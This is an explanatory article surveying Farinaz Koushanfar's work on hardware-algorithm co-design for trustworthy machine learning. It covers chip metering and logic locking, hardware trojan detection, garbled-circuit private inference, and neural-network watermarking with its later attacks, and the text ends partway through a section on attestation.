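# Farinaz Koushanfar on designing hardware and algorithms together for trustworthy machine learning

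## What Koushanfar argues, and its origin in protecting chips (2001–2014)

Farinaz Koushanfar is a professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of California San Diego, where she co-directs a research centre for machine intelligence, computing and security. She earned her doctorate at Berkeley and spent nine years on the faculty of Rice University in Texas before moving to San Diego in 2016.

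Much of Koushanfar's work is about making computing trustworthy when some of the people involved have reasons to cheat. For machine learning, that means keeping users' data private, letting the owner of a model prove that a copy is theirs, and detecting tampering with the model or the chip it runs on. She argues that engineers have to choose the algorithm, software and hardware together, so that the limits of each shape the other two, because they cannot add these properties to a finished system. This approach is called co-design, and on her UC San Diego biography page she lists the invention of co-design methods for "low overhead robust and safe AI/LLM" (an LLM is a large language model).

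Two complaints about adding protection late underlie this argument. The first is that unplanned encryption or checking can slow a system so much that people switch the protection off, which is presumably why "low overhead" comes first in that phrase. The second is that someone else can remove whatever is added afterwards. In *Active Hardware Metering for Intellectual Property Protection and Security* (2007), Alkabani and Koushanfar made this second complaint about the chip identifiers of the time, which they called "easy to tamper and remove" because the circuit that produced them was separate from the chip's function. The complaint grew out of a problem about counting chips.

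### What the foundry gets

Chip designers describe what a circuit should do in a hardware description language, which looks much like program code. Software then translates the description into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the wires between them, in a process called logic synthesis, which also optimizes the circuit for size and speed. Other tools give every gate a position. The finished layout goes to a foundry, a factory that turns it into masks (roughly, stencils) and prints the chips. A design for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure after manufacture, is instead delivered as a file and needs no masks of its own.

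Companies such as Intel and IBM used to design and manufacture their chips in-house. Koushanfar and Qu noted in *Hardware Metering* (2001) that contract foundries had by then taken almost a third of world output, and that the fastest-growing chip firms owned no factory. A foundry receives the complete design and already has the masks, so an extra chip costs it very little. But the designer cannot see how many chips the foundry makes, or whether it has changed the design.

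A trained neural network has a similar weakness because, like a chip design, it is expensive to make and cheap to copy. The network consists of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of input numbers by stored weights, adds up the results and usually applies a simple nonlinear step. Its outputs, called activations, feed the next layer. Training sets the weights, and the whole network can then be stored as a file. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025) point out in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* that this file can embody a private data set, a lot of computing and custom training methods, which makes it worth stealing.

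### Counting chips

Koushanfar and Qu introduce their problem with the example of a start-up that orders 10 million chips. Two million sell almost at once, then sales dry up, and a market survey finds about 12 million similar products in use. The start-up suspects its foundry but can't prove anything, because all the chips are identical and illegal copies can't be told from legal ones.

Their remedy, hardware metering, was to make each chip slightly different inside. One set of masks prints identical chips, so the designer leaves a small part of the control circuit programmable and loads a different setting into each chip after fabrication. All the settings produce the same outputs, but they change internal details such as which register (a small storage slot) holds which intermediate value.

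Assigning values to registers amounts to colouring a graph. Each value is a node, each register is a colour, and an edge joins two values that the chip needs at the same time, so joined nodes must have different colours. The graphs of real designs are sparse and have a great many equally good colourings. A test case with only 15 registers had more than 1.3 trillion.

The designer then buys chips on the open market and reads their identities. Two chips with the same identity are evidence of overproduction, and so is one whose identity the foundry never reported. How many chips does the designer have to buy? Suppose there are $n$ legitimate identities and the foundry has secretly made $k$ chips of each, so that $N = kn$ chips exist. If the designer picks $l$ of them at random, the chance of seeing no duplicate is

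$$\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\left(1-\frac{i(k-1)}{N-i}\right)$$

For 1,000 identities and a foundry that might have doubled the run, Koushanfar and Qu put the designer's confidence at 46.64% after 50 chips without a match and 92.62% after 100. The word "confidence" slightly overstates the result, because these percentages are the chance that the test would have caught a doubled run, not the chance that the foundry is honest. A foundry that overproduced by only a tenth would be harder to catch.

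The larger weakness is that the designer gets evidence only after the illegal chips have sold. In *Hardware Metering: A Survey*, Koushanfar classes this method as passive because it identifies chips but does not stop them from working.

### Locking them

In Alkabani and Koushanfar's 2007 scheme, called active metering, a chip leaves the factory unable to work until it receives a key that only the designer can compute.

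Most digital chips have a control circuit that steps through a set of states, much as a washing machine goes from filling to washing to spinning. The circuit stores its current state in flip-flops, which are one-bit memories, and $k$ flip-flops can represent $2^k$ states. The designer adds flip-flops, which create many extra states in which the chip does nothing useful. Certain sequences of inputs lead from the extra states to the reset state, where normal operation begins. Anyone with the map of states can find such a sequence.

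Manufacturing leaves small differences between transistors, and Alkabani and Koushanfar used these to give each chip an identity. Each bit comes from a pair of cross-coupled gates that settles to 0 or 1 depending on a tiny mismatch between its transistors, so nobody at the foundry can choose its value. At power-up these bits load into the flip-flops, which puts each chip in a more or less random starting state of its own. The gate circuit's inventors had reported that 96% of the bits were stable, so the scheme must also tolerate some errors.

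Take a small controller with 8 working states. It needs 3 flip-flops. Add 20 more and there are 23, which represent $2^{23}$ = 8,388,608 states, of which 8 are working ones. A chip that powers up at random lands in a working state once in 1,048,576 times. (Alkabani and Koushanfar's own example has 100 working states and 30 flip-flops in all, and the chance is below one in ten million.)

Giving each chip a distinct power-up state takes more bits than preventing accidental unlocking. Two chips that share a power-up state also share a key, and shared states are much more common than one would guess, for the same reason that shared birthdays are. With 23 bits and a run of 1,000 chips, the chance that some pair matches is about 6%. With 10,000 chips, a match is nearly certain. A designer who plans to sell millions of chips therefore needs far more than 23 bits.

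To unlock a new chip, the foundry reads its flip-flops with ordinary test equipment and sends the values to the designer. The designer finds that state on the map, works out a route to the reset state and sends back the inputs that follow it. The foundry stores this key in the chip's memory. Guessing a key is impractical because even ten steps with 8-bit inputs allow $2^{80}$ sequences, and only a few work, although the designer builds in more than one route. The designer can also add "black hole" states that have no exit, so a wrong guess may make the chip unusable. Similar transitions let the designer disable a chip remotely after sale.

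This protection adds little overhead, because the control circuit usually takes up less than 1% of a chip. It is also hard to remove, because Alkabani and Koushanfar scattered the identity gates among the ordinary ones and mixed the extra states with the real ones, leaving no separate lock to cut out. The later argument for co-design already appears here, since the protection is part of the function and synthesis software builds both.

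They listed nine attacks on the scheme. In one, the foundry uses invasive tools to force a locked chip into the power-up state of an unlocked one, then replays the known key. To counter this, they made the working states themselves depend on the chip's identity, so that a key from one chip would not work on another. The whole scheme depends on a foundry being unable to reconstruct the map of states, even with the complete netlist. In 2007 they supported this assumption by calling the reconstruction computationally intractable. Koushanfar added formal security proofs in *Provably Secure Active IC Metering Techniques for Piracy Avoidance* (2012). The proofs connect the lock to point functions, which respond to one secret input. Cryptographers have ways of hiding that input inside a program.

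In March 2008, Jarrod Roy, Koushanfar and Igor Markov followed with a simpler kind of lock called EPIC, short for "Ending Piracy of Integrated Circuits". *Phys.org* described it in *Microchip fingerprints used to lock out chip pirates* (2008) as a new form of the same technology that uses public-key cryptography. The designer inserts an extra gate into selected wires in the netlist, with one bit of a key as each gate's second input, and leaves the state machine unchanged. An XOR gate passes a signal unchanged when its key bit is 0 and flips it when the bit is 1; an XNOR gate does the reverse. A wrong key flips signals all over the chip, so the outputs are garbage. Each chip generates its own public and private keys, which let the designer encrypt the unlocking key so that only that chip can read it.

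This is logic locking, and on her biography page Koushanfar claims the patented invention of both the state-machine and the gate version.

### How the locks broke

The gate version attracted a large research field. Researchers trusted it mainly because a 256-bit key has about $10^{77}$ possible values. From 2015, researchers attacked locked netlists with SAT solvers, general-purpose programs that search for values satisfying a set of logical constraints. The solvers recovered the keys of the leading schemes, including ones that designers had hardened against earlier attacks. A long key gave little protection because the solvers could rule out many wrong keys at once.

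According to Mahfuz, Bhunia and Chakraborty (2024) in *X-DFS*, designers next produced locks such as Anti-SAT and CAS-Lock, which either slow each step of the solver or force it to take many more steps. With some of these locks, the chip still mostly worked under a wrong key. Attackers could also find the protective block and remove it. This second weakness repeats the 2007 complaint, because designers had gone back to something close to an attachment to defeat the solver.

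Later locks were designed to be harder to distinguish from the circuit around them. One embeds the circuit's logic in a block cipher, a standard building block of encryption. Meanwhile, attackers trained machine-learning models to guess key bits from the pattern of gates around each lock. Because these attacks examine only the nearby gates, the effort grows with the length of the key and hardly at all with the size of the chip. Defences against these attacks also exist.

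Mahfuz and colleagues responded by automating the defender's side. Their software inserts key gates at random, attacks the result, records which insertions survived the attack, and trains an explainable model on those records so that a person can read rules for where to insert key gates. In their example, a 256-bit key in a design of 60,000 gates, with three kinds of gate to choose from, allows $\binom{60{,}000}{256} \times 3^{256}$ arrangements, too many for anyone to search by hand.

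The contest was still unresolved as of late 2024, but people use locks anyway. The University of Maryland (2021), announcing a tutorial that Koushanfar co-organised, described a locking tool called ASSURE as already in use among American defence designers. A designer who locks a chip in 2026 is probably delaying attackers for an unknown length of time, which may be worthwhile if the chip will be obsolete in three years. That falls well short of the 2007 promise that nobody could use a chip without the designer's explicit consent. For the wider argument, this seems to show that building protection in at the design stage makes it harder to remove but doesn't by itself make it sound.

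### Chips with something extra in them

A foundry that can make extra chips can also alter the chips it makes. A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a circuit that stays dormant until a rare condition sets it off. It has a trigger, which detects the condition, and a payload, which does the damage. In *A Survey of Hardware Trojan Taxonomy and Detection* (2010), Tehranipoor and Koushanfar describe a research team that modified an open-source processor so that an intruder could log in with full privileges and no password. The change added less than 1% more logic, though the timing overhead was about 12%.

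The factory's tests can miss added gates because engineers design them to find manufacturing faults, working from the netlist of the clean design. The tests can exercise every gate in that netlist without revealing one that an attacker added. Random inputs are also unlikely to activate the trigger. If it requires one particular pattern on 32 wires, they will produce that pattern about once in 4.3 billion tries. Taking a chip apart layer by layer is slow and costly, and it proves little about the other chips, since an attacker may have altered only part of the production run.

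The survey also raises a problem for active metering, because the hidden states that let a designer lock and disable a chip could hide a trojan just as well. A vendor who sells circuit blocks to other companies could plant one this way, and the buyer could not separate it from the function they paid for.

Detection has to rely on side effects. Even a dormant trojan usually draws some current and may slow the wires it touches. But current and delay also vary randomly from chip to chip. Active metering uses this randomness to give each chip its identity, but here it hides the effects of a small trojan.

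Koushanfar and Mirhoseini (2011), in *A Unified Framework for Multimodal Submodular Integrated Circuits Trojan Detection*, tried to detect Trojans despite the noise by estimating the properties of every gate. They could measure only totals from outside the chip, such as the leakage current of the whole chip or the delay along a path. Each total is a sum over gates, and a gate's contribution depends on its inputs. In an example from Koushanfar's survey of metering, a two-input NAND gate leaks 37.84 nanoamperes when both inputs are 0 and 454.5 when both are 1. Measuring with different inputs therefore gives different linear equations, and after roughly as many measurements as there are gates, it is possible to solve for how far each gate departs from its nominal value.

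The equations don't include a trojan gate, so its current is counted in the estimates for neighbouring gates, making them look abnormal. Finding the best set of abnormal gates is NP-hard, meaning no efficient exact method is known. But each gate added to the set improves the fit by less than the one before, a property called submodularity. For problems with this property, a greedy search, which adds the best remaining gate at each step, comes within a constant factor of the optimum.

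They did this separately for delay, static current and dynamic current, then combined the three results by vote. On benchmark circuits with modelled variation, they detected a single-gate trojan close to 100% of the time across 100 chips if it sat where all three measurements were sensitive. The exception was the rule requiring a unanimous vote, which detected fewer trojans but raised fewer false alarms.

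That is an impressive result, but on small circuits. One of the benchmarks had 206 gates, while commercial processors of the time had hundreds of millions of transistors. Koushanfar and Mirhoseini acknowledged other limits. Their method misses a trojan whose power is switched off, because it draws no current, and one that the test inputs never reach. Their sensitivity map would also show an attacker the best places to hide a trojan. Two years later, Hu, Nowroz, Koushanfar and colleagues wrote in *High-Sensitivity Hardware Trojan Detection Using Multimodal Characterization* (2013) that delay and leakage tests work poorly on complex chips, and they turned to thermal and power measurements.

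### Other people's co-design

Many other researchers also want engineers to settle these matters early. In *Trustworthy Hardware* (2010), Karri, Rajendran and colleagues were already urging chip makers to treat trust as a design goal. Lee and colleagues still count trojans among the three main classes of threat to neural-network chips, and they review defences at the levels Koushanfar wants people to design together: circuits, architectures and algorithms. At King's College London, Rajendran, Simeone and Al-Hashimi explicitly argue for joint design in *Towards Efficient and Trustworthy AI Through Hardware-Algorithm-Communication Co-Design* (2023), but they use "trustworthy" to describe a model whose stated confidence matches how often it is right, running on hardware that wastes less energy. They want to use the randomness of physical devices to represent uncertainty, whereas active metering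 used it to tell one chip from another. Koushanfar's designs instead start from an adversary who wants to copy, spy or sabotage. Her tools come from chip design, above all logic synthesis, which she later applied to computing on encrypted data before taking up watermarks, attestation and trojans for neural networks.

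## Chip-design tools for computing on private data (from 2015)

In *The Fusion of Secure Function Evaluation and Logic Synthesis*, Hussain, Riazi and Koushanfar claim that industrial chip-design tools beat the compilers that researchers had built specifically for computing on private data. Secure function evaluation lets two parties compute something together without showing each other their inputs. For instance, a hospital may want a diagnosis from a company's neural network without revealing the patient's scan, while the company wants to sell diagnoses without giving away the network. Running a neural network this way is called private inference.

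Chip design is relevant because the main protocols need the computation as a netlist. Cryptographers had been writing their own software to produce netlists since 2004, but chip companies had been working on the same problem since about 1979, with far more money.

### One garbled gate

Andrew Yao's garbled circuit, from 1986, is easiest to follow with a single AND gate. Alice holds one input bit, $a$, and Bob holds the other, $b$. Alice picks two random keys for each wire, one to stand for 0 and one for 1. Call them $A_0$ and $A_1$ for her wire, $B_0$ and $B_1$ for Bob's, and $C_0$ and $C_1$ for the output. She then encrypts the gate's truth table row by row:

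| $a$ | $b$ | Alice encrypts | using the keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $C_0$ | $A_0$, $B_0$ |
| 0 | 1 | $C_0$ | $A_0$, $B_1$ |
| 1 | 0 | $C_0$ | $A_1$, $B_0$ |
| 1 | 1 | $C_1$ | $A_1$, $B_1$ |

She shuffles the rows and sends them to Bob, along with the key for her own bit. The key is a random string, so Bob can't tell whether it stands for 0 or 1.

Bob also needs the key for his bit. If he asked for it, Alice would learn the bit, and if she sent both keys, he could decrypt more than one row. So they use oblivious transfer, a protocol in which Alice offers two messages and Bob receives the one he chooses, without Alice learning which. Bob can now decrypt exactly one row, which gives him an output key, and he doesn't know which bit that key stands for either. In a larger circuit, he uses it as an input key for the next gate and continues through the netlist. At the end, Alice tells him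 which bits the final keys stand for.

Each AND gate requires doing some encryption and sending a table. Later improvements cut the table from four rows to two, or 32 bytes per gate with 128-bit keys.

Alice doesn't have to encrypt or send anything for an XOR gate, thanks to a trick that Vladimir Kolesnikov and Thomas Schneider published in 2008. She picks one secret string $\Delta$ and makes the two keys on every wire differ by it, so that $A_1 = A_0 \oplus \Delta$ and $B_1 = B_0 \oplus \Delta$, where $\oplus$ means XOR applied bit by bit. For an XOR gate she sets $C_0 = A_0 \oplus B_0$, and Bob XORs the two keys he holds. If neither key stands for 1, he gets $C_0$. If exactly one does, he gets $C_0 \oplus \Delta$, which is $C_1$. If both do, the two $\Delta$s cancel and he gets $C_0$ again. XNOR and NOT gates don't need anything encrypted or sent either.

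The goal is therefore to use as few non-XOR gates as possible, even if that means using many more XOR gates. A chip designer would not normally make this trade, because an XOR gate takes up more silicon than an AND gate.

### TinyGarble

Synthesis tools read the cost of each kind of gate from a library file, which the user can replace. For TinyGarble (2015), Koushanfar and her colleagues wrote libraries that made XOR gates free and let an industrial tool do the rest. Hussain and colleagues compare the results with those of Frigate, a 2016 compiler that had beaten all the other custom ones. The numbers are counts of non-XOR gates:

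| Function | Frigate | TinyGarble | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES encryption, 128-bit | 10,383 | 6,400 | 38% |
| Hamming distance, 160-bit | 719 | 159 | 78% |
| Sum, 1,024-bit | 1,025 | 1,023 | 0.2% |
| Multiplication, 32-bit | 995 | 993 | 0.2% |
| 5×5 matrix product, 32-bit | 128,252 | 127,225 | 0.8% |

The first two rows support the claim. (The Hamming distance is the number of places in which two strings of bits differ.) For arithmetic, the gain is almost zero because each carry in a sum needs one AND gate and Frigate had already removed nearly everything else. Neural networks consist mostly of multiplications and additions, so better synthesis alone could do little for them.

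Reliability was another argument for the industrial tools. Frigate's developers had found that six of the earlier compilers crashed on valid programs and that three of those also produced wrong netlists, though many of these faults were later fixed. Hussain and colleagues concede that custom compilers can offer richer languages and be easier to use.

TinyGarble also borrowed clocked circuits from chip design. A chip can add two long numbers with a one-bit adder by running it once per bit and keeping the carry in a flip-flop. Alice and Bob can do the same. They still need fresh keys and tables at every step, so they encrypt and send as much as before, but the software only holds a tiny netlist in memory. Garbling also gets faster once that netlist fits in the processor's cache. For stable matching, which pairs up two groups of $n$ people according to private preferences, the netlist shrinks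 from the order of $n^4 \log n$ gates to $n^2 \log n$. With 100 people in each group, it is about 10,000 times smaller.

A processor is a clocked circuit, so you can garble a whole one and run ordinary compiled programs on it. The naive approach garbles every part of the processor for every instruction. Koushanfar's group built ARM2GC to skip gates whose values can be worked out from the program, which is public. For a 32-bit Hamming distance, it garbled about 8,400 times fewer gates than an earlier garbled processor. This partly answers the complaint about programmers.

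### Changing the network to suit the cryptography

Koushanfar's group first tried garbling whole neural networks in a system called DeepSecure. Multiplication was the problem, because the work it requires grows with the square of the number of bits. One small network for recognising handwritten digits needed 9.67 seconds and 791 megabytes of traffic per image.

Chameleon (2018) moved multiplications out of the garbled circuit. It splits each number into two random-looking shares that add up to it and gives one to each party. Each party can add its own shares without communicating with the other. Multiplying requires matching random numbers that a third party or trusted hardware prepares in advance. Chameleon still uses garbled circuits for steps such as comparisons. This cut the digits task to 2.24 seconds and 10.5 megabytes, but the parties now had to exchange messages at every layer.

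In *XONN* (2019), Riazi, Samragh, Koushanfar and colleagues, including three Microsoft researchers, changed the network instead. They trained networks whose weights and internal activations are all +1 or −1. The product of two such numbers is +1 if they match and −1 if they don't. If −1 is written as 0, an XNOR gate computes this product. For two lists of $n$ such numbers with $p$ matches, the sum of the products is $p - (n - p) = 2p - n$.

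For example, (+1, −1, +1, +1) and (+1, +1, −1, +1) are 1011 and 1101 in bits. Their XNOR is 1001, which has two 1s, so their dot product is 2×2 − 4 = 0. Multiplying the matching entries and adding them gives the same result, 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0.

Although the XNOR gates are free, counting the matches takes non-XOR gates. Counting them is nearly the same as computing a Hamming distance, the function TinyGarble had improved most. Going by the figures in the table, it takes about 159 non-XOR gates for lists of 160 numbers, whereas the same sum of products with 32-bit numbers would take about 164,000. The real saving is smaller, since networks rarely need 32 bits and binary ones need more neurons. Riazi and colleagues report an average of 21 times fewer gates.

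The user's data, such as the brightness of a pixel, isn't binary, but the first layer's weights are +1 or −1, so the layer only adds or subtracts each pixel. The user offers both the pixel's value and its negative, each masked with a random number, and the server picks one by oblivious transfer without revealing the weight. This is about six times faster than garbling the layer.

On the CIFAR-10 set of small colour photographs, XONN took 5.79 seconds per image and was 81.85% accurate. Chameleon took 52.67 seconds and Gazelle, the fastest earlier system, took 15.48 seconds, both with 81.61% accuracy. Riazi and colleagues raised Gazelle's time from 12.9 seconds to account for a protection that its developers had described but not implemented. This adjustment seems fair, though it widens the gap. On a malaria test using cell images, XONN took about half a second and was 95% accurate.

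XONN needs the same number of exchanges regardless of how many layers the neural network has, which helps when messages are slow to arrive. But it sent 2.6 gigabytes per photograph, about twice as much as Gazelle, and its timings were measured on a local network. At 100 megabits per second, the transfer alone would take three and a half minutes. *FOBNN* (2024), a later binary-network system, replaces some of the resource-intensive operations that XONN left unchanged.

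COINN (2021), from Koushanfar's group, drops the one-bit rule. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (Jandali, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a search program chooses the number of bits for each layer by weighing accuracy against the resources the secure computation needs. COINN also makes many weights in a layer equal, so that $wx_1 + wx_2 + wx_3$ can be computed as $w(x_1 + x_2 + x_3)$, with one multiplication instead of three. On a local network, COINN ran 4.7 to 14.4 times faster than the best earlier systems, and it handled neural networks of more than 100 layers. It is the clearest case of co-design in this line of work, since neither the neural network nor the circuit is fixed in advance.

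### "Hardware to the Rescue"

From about 2020, Koushanfar argued publicly that new hardware should close the remaining gap. She co-signed *Trustworthy AI Inference Systems* (Cammarota, Schunter and colleagues, 2020), an industry research view that attributes slow adoption mainly to the difficulty of programming these methods and to their overhead. Existing chips also lack suitable data types for homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic directly on encrypted numbers but uses long polynomials with very large coefficients. The signatories wrote that new standardized hardware "would be a game changer".

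In October 2021 she made this case to computer architects in the tutorial that the University of Maryland announced. Her part covered hardware for garbling circuits and for homomorphic encryption. A month later she gave a keynote, *Machine Learning on Encrypted Data: Hardware to the Rescue*, at a hardware-security workshop (Koushanfar, 2021).

Her group, ACES Lab, had already built some of this hardware. According to the lab's *Research* web page, its FASE accelerator garbled circuits at least 110 times faster per core than earlier accelerators. MAXelerator, an FPGA design for matrix multiplication only, was four times faster than FASE at that task.

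A New York University group reached similar conclusions independently. *Towards Fast and Scalable Private Inference* (Mo, Garimella and colleagues, 2023) describes a garbled-circuit accelerator that is 589 times faster than an ordinary processor, or 2,627 times with faster memory. In the group's measurements, processing one image with ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer neural network, took about 34 minutes under a typical mixed protocol: 1,080 seconds for homomorphic encryption, 225 for garbling and evaluating, and 747 to send 41 gigabytes of garbled tables over a 5G link. Even infinitely fast chips would not shorten the data transfer, and eliminating it requires changing the protocol or the neural network, so these figures support co-design more than hardware alone.

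### Accuracy, honesty and cost

Binary networks lose accuracy, and XONN compensates by making them wider. Its CIFAR-10 network started three times wider than the baseline, and the software then pruned the least useful neurons. Running time grows almost with the square of the width, so widening the network cancels part of the time saved by the free gates. On one of the digit networks, XONN was still slightly less accurate, at 98.64% against about 99%. COINN handles the accuracy loss better, with accuracy up to 4.7% higher than that of earlier networks adapted for secure computation.

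It may also be possible to leave the model unchanged. In *SoK*, Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 systems that run language models under homomorphic encryption. Only a fifth of the implementations kept the standard model and encrypted the whole prompt, but the reviewers found that this approach keeps accuracy high for models as large as Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights).

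XONN's security proof assumes that both sides follow the protocol and only try to learn what they can from the messages. This is reasonable for a hospital and a supplier under contract, but less so for strangers on the internet. Riazi and colleagues say that standard methods can protect a pure garbled circuit against cheating. Alice garbles many copies of the circuit, Bob makes her open some at random to check them, and he evaluates the rest, which multiplies the work. They knew of no practical equivalent for mixed protocols. COINN is a mixed protocol, so it seems to have given up this option for speed. Most of the field also assumes that both sides follow the protocol. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) examined 62 systems for transformers, the type of network behind language models, in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, and 55 make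 this assumption.

The objection that has held up best is that these methods take too many computing resources. Jandali and colleagues expect Chameleon's approach to extend directly to language models, and conclude that private inference for them is achievable "without having to compromise privacy or performance". They give no running time for a language model, and other groups' measurements don't support that conclusion.

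Das and colleagues estimate that private inference for a 70-billion-parameter model is three to five orders of magnitude slower than ordinary inference. The largest model anyone had run under full, conventional cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters, a record set in 2024. SIGMA, the system that ran it, takes about 38 seconds per token (a word or piece of a word), so a 200-token answer would take over two hours. That figure excludes preparing and delivering hundreds of gigabytes of key material for each query. For a 70-billion-parameter model, Das and colleagues project between two minutes and several hours per token, depending on the protocol, compared with tens of milliseconds without protection.

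Homomorphic encryption is improving quickly. In *TurboFHE*, You, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018, in 24.6 seconds on one A100 graphics processor. The developers of the encrypted version they started from had reported 602 seconds. On eight newer processors, processing a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B took 21.6 seconds, not including the time to generate an answer. These gains came from a compiler that plans the work around the particular machine, which is a kind of co-design, but the processors were commercially available. Making homomorphic encryption practical may not require the special chips that Koushanfar had in mind.

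The overhead falls much further if the model doesn't have to be secret. Gupta, Katz and Miers (2026), in *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference*, split the work between two servers, which may cheat but must not collude. The user can check the answer, and the servers do no more work than in ordinary inference. Using Llama 2-70B this way takes 179 megabytes of storage on the user's side, compared with 140 gigabytes to run it locally. But the method only works for models whose weights are public, so it doesn't help the company that wants to sell diagnoses and keep its model secret.

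For that company, private inference in 2026 is practical if the network is small or the customer can wait. Cammarota and colleagues pointed out that speed matters relatively little in medical diagnosis, where a wrong answer can be fatal. Cryptography alone is still far from making a private chatbot with a secret model practical for everyday use. A trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor, can run a model at close to normal speed, but the data is unencrypted inside it and the user has to trust the hardware.

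## Marking neural networks and checking them on the device (from 2018)

Hardware metering gave each chip an identity by choosing among many equally good register assignments. An owner can mark a trained network in the same way, by picking a setting of its weights that also encodes a signature. This works because trained networks usually have far more weights than their task needs, and many settings of those weights give nearly the same accuracy.

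Koushanfar made this the theme of a 2022 keynote on IP protection for deep learning. Her abstract is on the *10th ACM Workshop on Information Hiding and Multimedia Security* page of MICS, the San Diego centre she co-directs. In it, she calls the surplus "over-parameterization" and describes hiding information in it. She also applies the co-design argument to protection, saying that owners need to think about it while they design and train a model.

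### A signature in the activations

A model watermark is a hidden signature that the owner can later read out of a suspect copy. In *DeepSigns*, Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar (2018) named chip watermarking as a forerunner of their method. The method has one version for when the owner can look inside the suspect copy (the white-box case) and another for when the owner can only send it inputs and see the answers (the black-box case).

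The white-box version of DeepSigns uses the activations of a hidden layer to store the signature. When a network classifies pictures, those of the same class produce similar activations, which form a cluster. DeepSigns puts the signature in the position of the cluster's centre.

The owner picks one or more classes and draws a random string of $N$ bits for each, along with a secret matrix $A$ of random numbers. Multiplying the centre of a cluster, a list $\mu$ of $M$ numbers, by $A$ gives a list $\mu A$ of $N$ numbers, in which a positive number stands for 1 and a negative one for 0. These signs are unrelated to her string at first, so she trains the network further with two extra penalties. One pulls each cluster together and pushes the clusters apart, and the other is large when the numbers in $\mu A$ have the wrong signs.

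Suppose a centre is (0.5, −1, 2) and the column of $A$ for the first bit is (1, 0.5, −0.25). The products sum to 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.5, so the bit reads 0. If the owner wants a 1, training has to move the centre slightly, for example to (1.2, −1, 2), which gives +0.2. In a layer with hundreds of activations, each one needs to move only a little.

To read the mark, she runs a small sample of her training pictures through the suspect network, averages the activations, multiplies by $A$ and compares the signs with her string.

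If a thief offers the model as an online service, the owner can't see its activations. For this case, she generates random images whose activations fall in regions where training data is rare, and gives each a random label. She trains the network briefly to produce those labels, then keeps only the images that the marked network labels correctly and the unmarked one didn't. She starts with 20 times as many images as she needs because many will fail this test.

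With 20 such images and ten classes, an unrelated network that guesses at random will match two labels on average. Rouhani and colleagues count a network as a copy if it matches at least eight, which a guessing network would do about once in 2,400 tries. They tested six unmarked networks and wrongly counted none as copies.

Neither version did much harm to accuracy:

| Network | Unmarked | Mark in activations | Mark in outputs |
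|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 98.54% | 98.13% | 98.59% |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 78.47% | 80.7% | 81.46% |
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 91.42% | 92.02% | 91.48% |

Rouhani and colleagues attribute the small gains to the extra training terms, which discourage the network from memorising its data.

They then pruned the marked networks by setting the smallest weights to zero. The mark in the wide network's activations survived the loss of 80% of the weights. The marks in the outputs were weaker, surviving 60% pruning on the digits and 35% on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning, or further training without the extra penalties, caused no bit errors in the activation marks even after 200 passes through the data, and the output marks also remained detectable. The activation marks in the two smaller networks had only 4 bits per chosen class. If the owner marks a single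 class, an unmarked network has a 1 in 16 chance of matching all 4 bits by luck, which isn't a problem with the wide network's 128 bits.

### Who was first

Koushanfar's claim on her UC San Diego biography page to the "creation of the first method for watermarking/ tracing deep AI/LLM models" is too broad. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, hid a 256-bit mark in a network 15 months before DeepSigns appeared. They multiplied the averaged weights of one layer by a secret random matrix and read the signs of the result, and they too argued that a network with surplus weights has many equally good solutions. Rouhani and colleagues acknowledged this work as the first attempt to watermark neural networks, and the history of the field in *WaterMAS* (2024) also starts with it.

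DeepSigns was new in using activations, which depend on the input as well as the weights, and in covering the white-box and black-box cases together. In a test where an attacker wrote a second mark over the first, between 31% and 53% of the bits in the 2017 mark came out wrong, but none in the DeepSigns mark did. In the keynote abstract, Koushanfar made the narrower claim that her group's frameworks were the first to embed signatures in activations and output behaviour. That claim is easier to defend for activations than for outputs, since two other groups had already published one-bit marks in the outputs.

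### One mark per customer

An owner who sells the same model to many customers may want to know which of them leaked it. *DeepMarks* (Chen, Rohani and Koushanfar, 2018) hides a different code in the weights of each customer's copy. Uchida and colleagues had already suggested individual marks, but customers could defeat simple ones by averaging their copies. The codes in DeepMarks still identify the culprits after averaging. In an example with seven customers, customer 6 has the code 1100110 and customer 7 has 1110001. If they average their models, only the positions where both have a 1 still read as 1, which gives 1100000, and no other group of customers produces that result. With 31 customers, Chen and colleagues identified every member of groups of up to five, with no false accusations in 10,000 simulated cases for each group size. In larger groups the detection rate fell, eventually to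 19%. The marked wide network was 92.03% accurate, compared with 91.85% before marking.

### Determined removal

DeepSigns and DeepMarks did well in tests that their own designers chose. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), at the University of Waterloo, tested eleven published watermarks against a much larger set of attacks in *SoK: How Robust is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?* The eleven included DeepSigns, DeepMarks and the 2017 scheme. An attack succeeded if it removed the mark and reduced accuracy by no more than five percentage points. None of the watermarks withstood every attack, and although no single attack removed all of them, combinations of attacks did.

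A removal attack from 2023 was worse for owners because it leaves the model's accuracy unchanged. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, repeated it on four kinds of network. The share of DeepSigns bits that matched fell from 100% to between 43% and 61% (guessing gives 50%). They then restored the mark completely by comparing the attacked model with the clean original, which an owner would normally have. Without this comparison, the DeepSigns scores stayed near 50%. They used only handwritten digits, so large models may behave differently.

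Language models have similar problems. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists fine-tuning, compression and merging with other models among the changes that can weaken a fingerprint.

A watermark can therefore still expose someone who copies a model without trying to hide it, but it gives much less protection against a capable thief than the 2018 results suggested. Logic locking also turned out to give less protection than early results suggested.

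### From proof of theft to permission to run

A watermark, like passive metering, helps only after someone has taken the model. Koushanfar's group next used marks to decide what may run, as active metering had done with keys. Attestation uses trusted hardware to check that the expected software or model is the one running. DeepAttest (2019) did this inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and let a network run outside the TEE only if the network carried the right mark.

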